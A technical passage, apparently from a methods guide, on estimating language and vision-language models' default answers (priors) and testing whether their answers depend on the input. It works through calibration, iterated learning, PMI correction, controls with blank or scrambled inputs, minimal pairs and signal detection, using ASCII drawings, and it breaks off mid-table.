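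For typed drawings, the equivalent filler would be the shuffled characters of real drawings. It would still contain many slashes, which may suggest mountains. Whether to count their effect as prior or evidence depends on the purpose of the measurement. A model that cannot reconstruct the columns responds to little more than the presence of slashes, so shuffled drawings would be a good way to find its default answer for drawings it can't read. An empty input would show its default answer when there are no characters.

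An estimate of a model's prior can also depend on the surrounding prompt. GPT-5.1's accuracy without images changed when the prompt said that the image was missing.

### Labels made of several tokens

Dividing by a filler probability is especially unreliable when some answers are longer than others. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long phrases start with very low ones. Suppose the model assigns "tent" 5% and "snow-capped mountain" 0.001% when given the filler, and 90% and 0.1% when given a clear drawing of a tent. "Tent" becomes 18 times as probable and "snow-capped mountain" 100 times as probable, so the corrected answer is "snow-capped mountain".

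*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found this effect in newer open models. Across eight classification tasks with labels of varying length, Llama 3.1 8B had an average macro-F1 of 54.2 without correction and 15.4 with contextual calibration applied to whole labels. Taking the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before calibration, to reduce the effect of length, gave a score of 63.5.

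Even this version lowered the score on the two tasks with the fewest labels, from 83.8 to 78.0 for sorting news by topic and from 42.3 to 38.2 for sorting film reviews into five grades. The researchers suggest that the correction was unnecessary there because the examples in the prompt had already shown the model these simple sets of labels.

### Averaging over real inputs

Zhou and colleagues propose batch calibration, which estimates a model's prior from real inputs instead of filler. They run the model on a batch of inputs and use the average probability it gives each label as the estimate. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or sending the model extra requests, and the averages can be updated as new inputs arrive. On 13 classification tasks with PaLM 2 and one worked example per prompt, it had the highest average score of the correction methods they compared.

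However, an average over real inputs also reflects what the model correctly read in them. If a model reads the camping shop's icons perfectly, its average will be 75% tent, 20% mountain and 5% house, whatever it expected beforehand, because those are the shares in the set. More generally, if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, their average equals the base rates.

A batch of similar inputs causes the opposite problem. If the model assigns 72% to mountain, 16% to house and 12% to tent for each of a hundred identical peaked drawings, the averages are the same three numbers. Dividing each answer's probability by its average gives 1 for all three, so the corrected scores no longer favor any answer.

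The method works best when the labels are about equally common and the inputs vary. Many benchmarks meet these conditions, but a user's own files may not.

### Letting each answer generate the next input

Iterated learning is a method from psychology in which a person's answer to one question determines the next. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 steps.

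The procedure resembles the game in which players take turns describing a drawing and drawing the description. With each turn, the drawing keeps less of the original and reflects more of the players' expectations. If an ideal Bayesian samples each answer from the posterior, the distribution of answers converges to the prior.

To see why, suppose the answers across many chains already follow the prior *p*(*h*). Generating an input *d* from each answer then produces each input with probability *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*)*p*(*h*). If the model samples a new answer from the posterior, the probability of answer *h* is Σ *p*(*h* | *d*)*p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*). The answers therefore still follow the prior after each step, and under mild conditions the chains converge to it from any starting point.

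The invented drawings show how quickly this can happen. Assume that a drawing either has the peaked shape or doesn't, and that 30% of mountains, 10% of houses and 60% of tents have it. All chains start with "tent":

| | mountain | house | tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After one new drawing | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| After two | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Prior | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains per question at a temperature of 1. The lifespan chains settled after about two steps, and the film earnings chains took 11. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film lengths and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common final answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. Its estimates of how long pharaohs reigned were more accurate than people's, which tend to be too long.

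They also checked whether the estimated priors could predict other answers, and the results gave the estimates modest support. GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein affected a gene, and the researchers compared its judgments with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. For proteins that switch a gene on, the typical error was 0.19 with the estimated prior and 0.21 with a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch it off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26, respectively, though the estimated prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgments.

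The method can also reveal expectations that a model doesn't state when asked directly. GPT-4 tended to avoid giving dates for speculative events, but the chains gave median years of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

### When the chain settles on a false prior

The proof requires the model to sample its answers from the posterior, so it doesn't hold for a model that always gives the most probable answer. In the drawing example, "mountain" is the most probable answer for both kinds of drawing (72% with the peak and about 53% without it). Every chain would end at "mountain", and the estimated prior would be 100% instead of 57%.

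*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) used coin flips to show that setting the temperature to 1 doesn't guarantee suitable sampling. In the task, a model is given the results of ten flips and predicts the number of heads in 100. The experimenter uses that prediction to generate ten new flips for the next round, forming a chain. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, consistent with a prior that most coins are completely biased.

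Cui and Yu offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and repeats the proportion it sees, so that seven heads in ten becomes 70 in 100. The next ten flips might give six heads or eight, so the proportion changes from step to step. Once all ten flips come up heads, the model predicts 100 heads from then on. The same happens with tails. On average the proportion stays the same, so 70% of the chains that start with seven heads end at all heads and 30% end at all tails.

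Running the chain from different starting points can reveal the problem, since a chain that has reached the true prior should not depend on where it began. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the starting value and closely matched the prediction for a model that repeats the proportion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every start. For lifespans, all six models tested reached much the same distribution wherever they began. Cui and Yu didn't test the GPT-4 model that Zhu and Griffiths used, so the explanation of its coin results remains open.

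A model can pass this test and still give a false prior. For example, the drawing chains that end at "mountain" do so from every starting point. A tester should therefore also check whether the model's answers to a single input vary as much as its probabilities imply.

The inputs must also be generated in the way the model's answers presuppose. Zhu and Griffiths chose each man's age uniformly from the ages up to his predicted lifespan. If GPT-4 answered as though people usually ask about older men, the chain would settle on something other than GPT-4's prior.

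### What image-caption loops can show

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built a similar chain from two models. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next text. The researchers ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using 100 varied starting texts at each of seven temperatures.

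One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all 700 loops fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, and palatial interiors. A mountain would fit well in another of the groups, landscapes and animals in dramatic light.

These look like default pictures. In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze told Scimex that he attributes them largely to what people photograph. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how often lighthouses or cathedrals appear in the training data, and several features of the loop could produce such pictures for other reasons.

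LLaVA was instructed to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" and in at most 50 words, which favors dramatic scenes and drops details that don't fit. In a test of four describing models and four image generators, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round of the loop, and the choice of generator for 0.2%.

Image generators also add details that nobody requested. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop in which "a happy day" became a wedding photo shoot and finally a walk in a garden. Every picture fitted the original words, but each new description included some of the added details. The loop can therefore drift even if no picture is especially likely beforehand.

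A motif may last because it is easy to copy. A lighthouse in a storm is easy to describe in 50 words and to redraw, so a loop that reaches that image tends to stay there, much like the coin chain at all heads. A scene to which both models assign a higher probability could still disappear if the descriptions kept omitting an essential detail.

The mix of motifs after 100 rounds may also differ from the long-run mix, because in longer runs, according to Scimex, the pictures sometimes switched to another generic motif after several hundred rounds. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures in another loop were already very similar from the second round, but this shows only that the loop had slowed down, not that it had settled.

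The number 12 is also only approximate, because the researchers used a method that divides any set of descriptions into groups, and they chose the number of groups by a rule of thumb. The same procedure found up to 20 groups among the 100 endings generated at a single temperature, more than among all 700 together.

The most basic problem is that the loop combines two models with different expectations, and neither necessarily generates inputs the way the other assumes, so even a fully settled loop would not reveal either model's prior. The study is good evidence that repeated description and redrawing favors a small range of generic pictures, but the share of each picture does not estimate a model's prior.

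### Dividing out the prior

Given an estimate of the prior, a common form of prior correction scores each answer *y* to an input *x* as

*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)^α

*p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives the answer after seeing the input, *p*(*y*) is its prior, and α sets the strength of the correction. In logarithms, the score is

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − α log *p*(*y*)

With α = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the answer and the input. It measures how much more probable the input makes the answer. By Bayes' rule, it ranks answers by their likelihood alone, meaning the probability of the input given the answer.

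In the original example, the slashes gave mountain 72%, house 16% and tent 12%. The table shows the corrected scores, rescaled to add up to 100%:

| Strength of correction (α) | mountain | house | tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

"Tent" ranks above "mountain" once α exceeds about 0.72. At full strength, "tent" scores well above "mountain" because the shape made "tent" about 2.5 times as probable and "mountain" only about 1.3 times.

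Whether this correction improves accuracy depends on the drawings. If the model's prior matches their base rates, the correction lowers accuracy from 72% to 12%, because the corrected model answers "tent" every time.

| Drawings | "Mountain" is right | "Tent" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates match the model's prior | 72% | 12% |
| All three objects equally common | 30% | 60% |
| Camping shop's icons | 12% | 87% |

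Full correction treats all answers as equally likely before the input is taken into account. When the true base rates are known, replacing the model's prior with them works better. Doing so gives "mountain" for the general collection and "tent" for the icons.

### Rare wordings and useful priors

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to use PMI. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of the probability to "bathtub". If the listed option is "whirlpool bath", its probability will be low even though the model favors an answer with a similar meaning. Dividing by the prior compensates for this, since "whirlpool bath" is also improbable without the question.

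They found that a model's probability for a phrase on its own was too erratic to serve as the prior, so they instead used the phrase's probability after a short prompt ending typical of the task, such as "the answer is:". The table shows some results for the largest GPT-3 model. "Prior alone" means choosing the option with the highest prior without seeing the question.

| Test | Blind guessing | Prior alone | Uncorrected | Corrected |
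|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |

The correction helped most on OpenBookQA, where the prior favored wrong options. It hurt on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where the prior alone did much better than blind guessing. One exception to this pattern is COPA, a two-option test. The prior alone was right 56% of the time, yet the correction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%. The correction also compensates for rare wordings, so it can help even when it removes some useful knowledge.

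Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reports the same conflict in newer vision-language models. The models chose from listed options, and Zhang compared the probabilities they gave to the option labels rather than having them write replies. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge, Zhang averaged the probability each answer received across the questions that offered it. In four Qwen models, this average correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often the answer was correct. Dividing each answer's probability by its average left each model with 2 to 15 fewer correct answers on a set of 1,145 questions.

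A high correlation is partly expected, because these models were usually right and an accurate model's average answers follow the correct ones whatever its prior. A test with plain gray images gives clearer evidence that the prior itself was useful. The models still chose the right option for 41% to 45% of the A-OKVQA questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the gray-image scores for the correction lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.6 points in all four models.

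The same correction helped one model on EuroSAT, which involves sorting satellite photographs into ten types of land. The smallest Qwen model gave "brushland" 50% on gray images and 26% on real ones, although only about 12% of the photographs showed it. Dividing out the gray-image prior raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 62.9%. The correction lowered the accuracy of the three larger models by 2.4 to 3.5 points. One of them gave "lake or sea" 80% on gray images, but its errors on real photographs mostly involved other types, so the correction addressed a mistake it rarely made.

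A model may favor an answer partly because of its position in the list. EuroSAT's options always came in the same order, so a preference for the first position looks like a preference for "annual crop". When Zhang reversed that order, 22% to 36% of the Qwen models' answers changed. Shuffling the list between questions helps separate the two preferences.

Zhang recommends checking the estimated prior on at least 50 to 100 questions with known answers before dividing by it. If the answers the prior favors are no more likely to be right than other answers, the correction may help. If the correlation between an answer's prior probability and its correctness is above about 0.5, the correction should not be applied. These thresholds are rules of thumb.

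### Contrasting answers with and without the image

Contrastive decoding applies a similar correction while the model writes. At each token, the software runs a vision-language model once with the image and once without it, then combines the two sets of logits:

(1 + α) × logit with image − α × logit without image

*BTS* (Shin, 2026) shows that this ranks tokens by log *p*(*y* | *x*) + α PMI, with the probabilities without the image as the prior. Unlike plain PMI, this score also includes the original probability. With α = 1, the drawing example gives mountain 71%, tent 24% and house 5%, so the answer is still mountain.

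A competing token scores higher only if its lead in PMI, multiplied by α, exceeds its deficit in log probability. "Tent" leads "mountain" by 0.69 in PMI and trails it by 1.79 in log probability, so it scores higher only if α is above about 2.6. Shin also excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which stops the correction from promoting very unlikely tokens.

The effect on real answers was small. Shin tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. On the hardest part, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, the correction raised accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50%. Out of 2,400 answers, it fixed 38 and made 16 correct ones wrong. When Shin used a noisy version of the image for the second run instead of removing it, accuracy fell to 80.71%. A noisy image can still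 contain information, so it isn't a reliable substitute for removing the image.

Even a gain in accuracy may not mean that a model uses the image better. In another model, LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from "no" to "yes". The model correctly identified more of the objects that were present but also said that more absent objects were present, which suggests that it had become more likely to say "yes" regardless of the image.

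The method did not help with longer descriptions. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph rose from 25.7% to 28.2%, and the descriptions became 16% shorter.

### Correcting only some answers

Correction can remove useful knowledge, so several methods apply it selectively. Shin's version corrects a content word only when the image made it less probable but it still ranks first. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this produced the same yes-or-no answers as constant correction on all 7,200 POPE questions. It was therefore no more accurate, but it changed the text of 70% to 76% fewer replies. On longer descriptions, it still increased the share of invented objects.

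*MAGIC* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects an answer only when its score is close to the runner-up's. A correction that changes each score by at most *B* can change the gap between them by at most 2*B*, so it can't replace a top answer whose lead is larger than that. MAGIC subtracts the scores for a black image from those for the real one. If the top two answers are still close, it may add back some of the visual evidence that the subtraction removed.

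Gu and colleagues tested this on questions where a model had given the same wrong answer with the real image and with a black one. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0% to 27%. But accuracy could not have fallen, because every original answer was wrong. With four options, picking one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time.

Ordinary questions are a better test of the method's practical value, because correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones. On these questions, correction that wasn't restricted to close decisions became harmful even when the top answer had only a small lead. Restricted correction raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy across six datasets from 80.58% to 81.10%.

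## Testing whether an answer depends on the input

Knowing a model's default answer doesn't show whether it gave a particular answer of "mountain" by default or because it read the drawing correctly. To find out, a tester has to change the drawing and see whether the answers change. This requires access to a model, a few hundred ASCII drawings and a count of the answers.

### Choosing the drawings and the options

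A balanced test set keeps a constant answer from scoring well. With ten kinds of object and 20 drawings of each, a model that always names the same kind is right 10% of the time. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), many scores held up after every image was removed because the models kept giving one answer that matched a frequent label.

The set should include objects that few people would guess, such as lobsters or anvils. If the model does well on common objects but gets almost no rare ones right, that suggests it is guessing, while similar scores on both are evidence against guessing. Rare objects can also be harder to recognize, so a few people should label the drawings first, and the tester should drop any drawing they label differently.

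The tester first asks the model to name the object in each drawing without giving it options, because a list of options can hide a default answer. In the second round, the tester offers four options that leave out the default. For a drawing of a tent, these might be "tent", "boat", "lamp" and "tree". If the model now picks "tent" for most drawings of tents, it had extracted some information from the drawings, but its default answer hid this in the first round. If it picks "tent" no more often than when it gets the same options without a drawing, it is still guessing, now from a shorter list.

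The wording of the question also needs checking. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) gives the example of the word "unusual" in a question, which steers a model toward an odd answer before it has used the picture.

In the second round, mountain drawings need an option such as "none of these", but a model that never picks it may be ignoring it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to questions about photographs. When they removed the photograph, six of seven models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. When they kept the photograph but added heavy noise to it, two of the six models that had never chosen "unknown" did so about 80% of the time.

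### Blank, scrambled and reordered drawings

The main comparison uses each drawing in several versions. Here is the small tent from earlier with two of its controls:

```
original         rows reordered   characters scrambled
    /\             / /\ \         \  / /
   /  \              /\             \   /
  / /\ \            /  \           \  /  \
```

The fourth version is blank, with the question unchanged. Each version keeps a different part of the information:

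| Version | What the model can still use |
|---|---|
| Blank | the question |
| Characters scrambled | also which characters occur, how often, and the line lengths |
| Rows reordered | also which characters are neighbors within a line |
| Original | also how the lines fit together |

If the model is guessing from its prior, it should give much the same mix of answers for all four versions. If the mix changes between the blank and the scrambled version, the model is responding to the characters, perhaps to a large number of slashes. A change between the reordered and the original version is evidence that the model uses the vertical layout, especially if it is also more accurate on the original. Drawings with more rows work better for this comparison, because randomly reordering three rows leaves them unchanged one time in six.

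de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, used a similar set of controls on models that steer a simulated car. Each model chose an action for 144 views of a road, and again for gray rectangles, random pixels, other views and no image at all.

MiniCPM-V-4.5 shows why testing with a blank version isn't enough. It chose "slow" for 142 of the 144 road views and "stop" for every gray, random or missing image. Compared with the blank image alone, its answers would seem to depend completely on the image. But its choices for real roads had no reliable relation to the distance of the car ahead. It responded to the presence of a road picture with a default answer. A language model could similarly report that a blank input contains no drawing and then call every drawing a mountain.

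The researchers also sent each road view twice. Kimi K3 gave the same answer both times for only 21% of the views, and its answers to the real and the blank image matched 23% of the time. Without the repeats, the low match between real and blank images would have looked like evidence that the model was using the picture. The tester should send each original drawing at least twice, and count a control as different only if it changes the answers more than a repeat does.

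Refusals can also produce a false difference. One model's replies to real and blank images differed only in how many were unusable, with 54 of 144 for blank images and 1 of 144 for real ones. The table should list refusals separately, because they show that the model detected that something was missing but not that it read the real drawings.

The test should use the same prompt that people will use in practice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B normally gave its most common action 37% of the time. With an added warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action, and that different images must produce different actions, that share rose to 93%.

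### Clues that survive the scrambling

A scrambled drawing can still reveal its subject. If the tents in the set are small and the mountains are large, the line lengths distinguish them. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) similarly reports that language models trained on scrambled sentences still learned something about word order, partly from neighboring pieces of words and partly because a sentence's length is related to its content. Whether the text was scrambled before or after tokenization also mattered. For drawings, it is safer to scramble the characters before tokenization, because moving whole tokens would keep fragments such as `/\` intact.

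A tester can estimate the leak by training a simple classifier on character counts and line lengths. If the classifier labels the scrambled drawings accurately, a language model's success on them doesn't show that the model can read a layout, and the test set needs drawings that are more alike in size and in the characters they use.

It is also a mistake to trust the original inputs just because the controls look clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset that hid the answer to each question in two code words, one in each of two texts. Neither text alone gave away the answer, but a model with both could score perfectly without understanding them. A drawing with the letters T, E, N and T down its margin, one per row, would have the same flaw. Reordering the rows would scramble both the word and the picture, so the drop in accuracy would look like evidence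 that the model had read the picture, even if it had read only the word.

### Editing one drawing

Scrambling changes everything at once. A minimal edit changes only the characters that determine the right answer:

```
tent             mountain
    /\               /\
   /  \             /^^\
  / /\ \           /    \
```

The second drawing has the same outline as the first, but with snow below the peak and no tent flap. The tester asks "Is this a tent or a mountain?" about each drawing in a separate conversation. A model guessing from its prior would answer "mountain" both times, so "tent" followed by "mountain" is evidence against such a guess.

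These pairs are simple to score. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) points out that a model that ignores the drawing and always gives the same answer to the same question gets exactly one member of each pair right. A model that samples its answers can get both right by luck. If it ignores the drawing and answers "mountain" with probability *p*, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

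*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language models on 687 pairs of images that differ by small edits that change the right answer. It reports how often a model got both images right. It also reports the collapse rate, which is how often a model gave the same answer to both images, among the pairs where it got at least one right.

| Model | Both right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
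| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |

Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of the four models but got fewer than half the pairs right. Its answers changed when the picture did, but the new answers were often wrong, so an answer can depend on the input without being correct. Some of the changes may not have come from the edit. In the driving test by de Curtò and colleagues, the same model gave inconsistent answers on 41% of identical images, though many of its replies there were cut short.

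With two possible answers, a model can also change its answer between the two inputs and get both wrong, calling the tent a mountain and the mountain a tent. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) counts the pairs in which the answer changed and the pairs in which both answers were right. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of pairs in which both answers were wrong.

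Separate conversations matter because a model may stick to its earlier answer. When Zhu and colleagues showed the edited image after the original in one conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus's share of correct pairs fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, but GPT-4o's rose from 23.3% to 31.0%.

An answer can also change because the edit disturbed the tokens. In Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, random character changes altered the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate. This can affect typed drawings too. Jia and colleagues took 100 drawings that Llava-v1.6-34B had named correctly and replaced 1% of the characters with spaces. The model then missed six, while people missed one. Each pair therefore needs a control edit that changes as many characters without changing what the drawing shows, such as moving a tuft of grass. Edits meant to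 change the answer should do so much more often than these neutral ones.

### When the same answer hides a difference

A model that answers "mountain" to both drawings may still be responding to the edit. For example, it might give "mountain" a probability of 95% for the mountain and 60% for the tent. In that case, adding the flap lowered the probability of "mountain", but not enough to change the answer.

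In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use pairs of questions to test whether an answer depends on the input. One pair asks whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the state of the room favors "yes" over "no" by the same amount in both cases. A model that takes the room into account but is biased toward acting may also answer "yes" both times, but it favors "yes" more strongly for the dry room.

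Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a photograph with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was there. Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. Their preference for "yes" was weaker than with the original photograph but stronger than with no image, which suggests that the rest of the scene still supported the old answer. If a model still answers "mountain" after a drawing is edited, the answer might likewise come from the outline that the two drawings share, so the tester should compare it with the answer to the blank version before calling it a default.

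### Sensitivity and response bias

Minimal pairs test whether a model detects one detail, while a full set of drawings tests how well its answers separate one class from the others. On a full set, the score on mountains alone can be misleading. For example, two hypothetical models each classify 20 drawings of mountains and 80 other drawings. Both answer "mountain" for 90% of the mountains, but Model A also gives that answer for 85% of the other drawings, compared with 10% for Model B.

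Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, describes such results with two numbers. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of mountains called "mountain". The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of other drawings called "mountain". Sensitivity and response bias are then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The theory assumes that each drawing gives the model some evidence for "mountain", that this evidence follows one bell curve for mountains and another for everything else, and that the model answers "mountain" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *d*′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A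 negative *c* means that the model answers "mountain" readily.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains called "mountain" | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other drawings called "mountain" | 68 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| *z*(*H*) | 1.282 | 1.282 |
| *z*(*F*) | 1.036 | −1.282 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.25 | 2.56 |
| Response bias, *c* | −1.16 | 0 |

If a model guesses from its prior, its *d*′ should be near zero. Model A's *d*′ is close to zero, and its strong bias toward "mountain" accounts for nearly all of its success on mountains. Model B's answers mostly depend on the drawings.

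Real models show the same pattern. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), models nearly always answered that an optical illusion was present, so they scored almost perfectly on genuine illusions and well below chance on pictures edited to remove the illusion. Two models can be equally sensitive and differ only in bias. On a video task in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a *d*′ of 0.51, but *c* was 0.08 for Qwen and −0.70 for Gemini. When the correct answer was "no", Gemini answered "yes" 67% of the time and Qwen 37%.

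If a model always answers "mountain", its hit and false-alarm rates are both 100%, and *d*′ is undefined because *z*(100%) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses a standard correction that replaces each rate *x*/*n* with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). This works well when the classes are the same size but distorts *d*′ when they aren't. The true sensitivity of a model that always answers "mountain" is zero, and with 50 mountains and 50 other drawings the corrected *d*′ is also exactly zero. With 20 mountains and 80 other drawings, the corrected rates are 97.6% and 99.4%, which gives a *d*′ of −0.52.

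Small differences in *d*′ between models with very different biases mean little. The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal widths in every language model it covered. When the widths differ, *d*′ changes with the threshold, even if the model reads the drawings equally well.

A model that answers "yes" to "Is this a mountain?" may be biased toward the word "yes" rather than toward mountains. Dong and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. In four of 16 models, a preference for the word "no" explained most of what had looked like reluctance to act.

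### A strong bias can be well founded

Model A's readiness to answer "mountain" looks like a fault, but whether it is one depends on the drawings it will meet. If a share *p* of them show mountains and all errors are equally bad, the bias that makes the fewest errors is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*′

In the test set, *p* is 20%, so with Model A's sensitivity the best *c* is 5.7, which means the model should almost never answer "mountain". In the collection from the earlier examples, where 57% of the drawings show mountains, the best *c* is −1.15. Model A's actual value is −1.16, so its bias is nearly perfect for that collection. It would be right about whether a drawing there shows a mountain 58% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "mountain". The model has therefore learned how common mountains are in the collection rather than how to read drawings.

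A tester can check how a model's bias responds to base rates by stating them in the prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal judge, going from 20% to 80% would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Base models shifted by less than this on average, and most of the models with further training shifted by more. In the drawing test, stating that few drawings show mountains should reduce "mountain" answers without changing *d*′ much, because the statement can improve a poorly placed threshold but gives the model no new information about any one drawing.

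### How much an answer tells about the drawing

*d*′ needs two classes. Mutual information also works with ten kinds of object and ten answers. It measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about what the drawing shows:

*I*(*X*; *A*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *A*)

*X* is the class of the drawing, *A* is the model's answer, and *H* is now the entropy in bits. If 20 of 100 drawings are mountains, the uncertainty about whether a drawing shows a mountain is 0.72 bits before anyone sees the model's answer.

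| Chance that the drawing shows a mountain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 20% |
| After "mountain" | 21% | 69% |
| After any other answer | 14% | 3% |
| Mutual information | 0.003 bits | 0.36 bits |

Model B's answers remove half of the uncertainty, and Model A's remove less than half a percent. If a model were guessing from its prior, its answers would remove none. A high value is evidence against guessing, but again not evidence that the answers are correct, since a model that called every tent a house and every house a tent would give perfect information about both while always being wrong.

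Even Model A's 0.003 bits is probably an overestimate, because chance alone makes answers look slightly informative in a limited sample. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the average excess as about (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1)/(2*n*) nats for *r* classes, *s* answers and *n* drawings. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. For two classes, two answers and 100 drawings, the excess is about 0.007 bits, more than twice Model A's total.

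With ten classes and ten answers, the same formula gives 0.58 bits for 100 drawings, so random answers could look more informative than Model B's. Subtracting the excess works only when most cells of the table contain enough drawings. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction lowered some estimates for sparse tables to as little as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

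A permutation test does not need the formula. The tester shuffles the model's answers among the drawings a few thousand times and counts how often the shuffled answers look as informative as the real ones. For Model A, 86 "mountain" answers assigned at random would match at least 18 of the 20 mountains about 44% of the time, so its 18 correct answers are not evidence that it used the drawings.

A stricter version of the test accounts for what the model can answer without the image. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that models got 49% to 60% of its questions right without the image, compared with 57% to 94% with it. Its permutation test swaps results only between questions that people found similarly hard and that the model answered equally well without the image, so a right answer doesn't count as evidence that the model used the image just because the question was easy to guess.

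### How many drawings and how many repeats

A hundred drawings are enough to tell Model A from Model B, but not to show that Model A's answers don't depend on the drawing. The 95% margin of error for Model A's *d*′ is about ±0.8 by the usual approximation, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 mountains. With 50 mountains and 50 other drawings, the margin would be about ±0.6.

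Edited versions of one drawing, such as a tent with different pegs, add less to a test than new drawings do, because a model that misreads one version tends to misread the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this effect with math problems built from templates. Across different selections of problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.24 points for ten variants of each of ten templates.

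Repeated sampling estimates how likely the model is to give each answer for one drawing. It doesn't show whether the answer depends on the drawing, and it can't make up for a small set of drawings. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in single-run results on a coding test. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the margin of error by 3% to 23%.

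Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four chatbots eye charts of the letter E turned in different directions. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini in its fast mode gave every letter the same label 96% of the time. But across all the charts, it labeled only 43% of the letters correctly.

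### What the wrong answers show

If the wrong answers in a confusion matrix come from the prior, they should follow the frequencies from the blank version. The tester can work out the expected pattern by removing the right answer from those frequencies and rescaling the rest. With blank-input frequencies of 57% mountain, 38% house and 5% tent, the wrong answers should look like this:

| Drawing | Expected wrong answers from a guessing model |
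|---|---|
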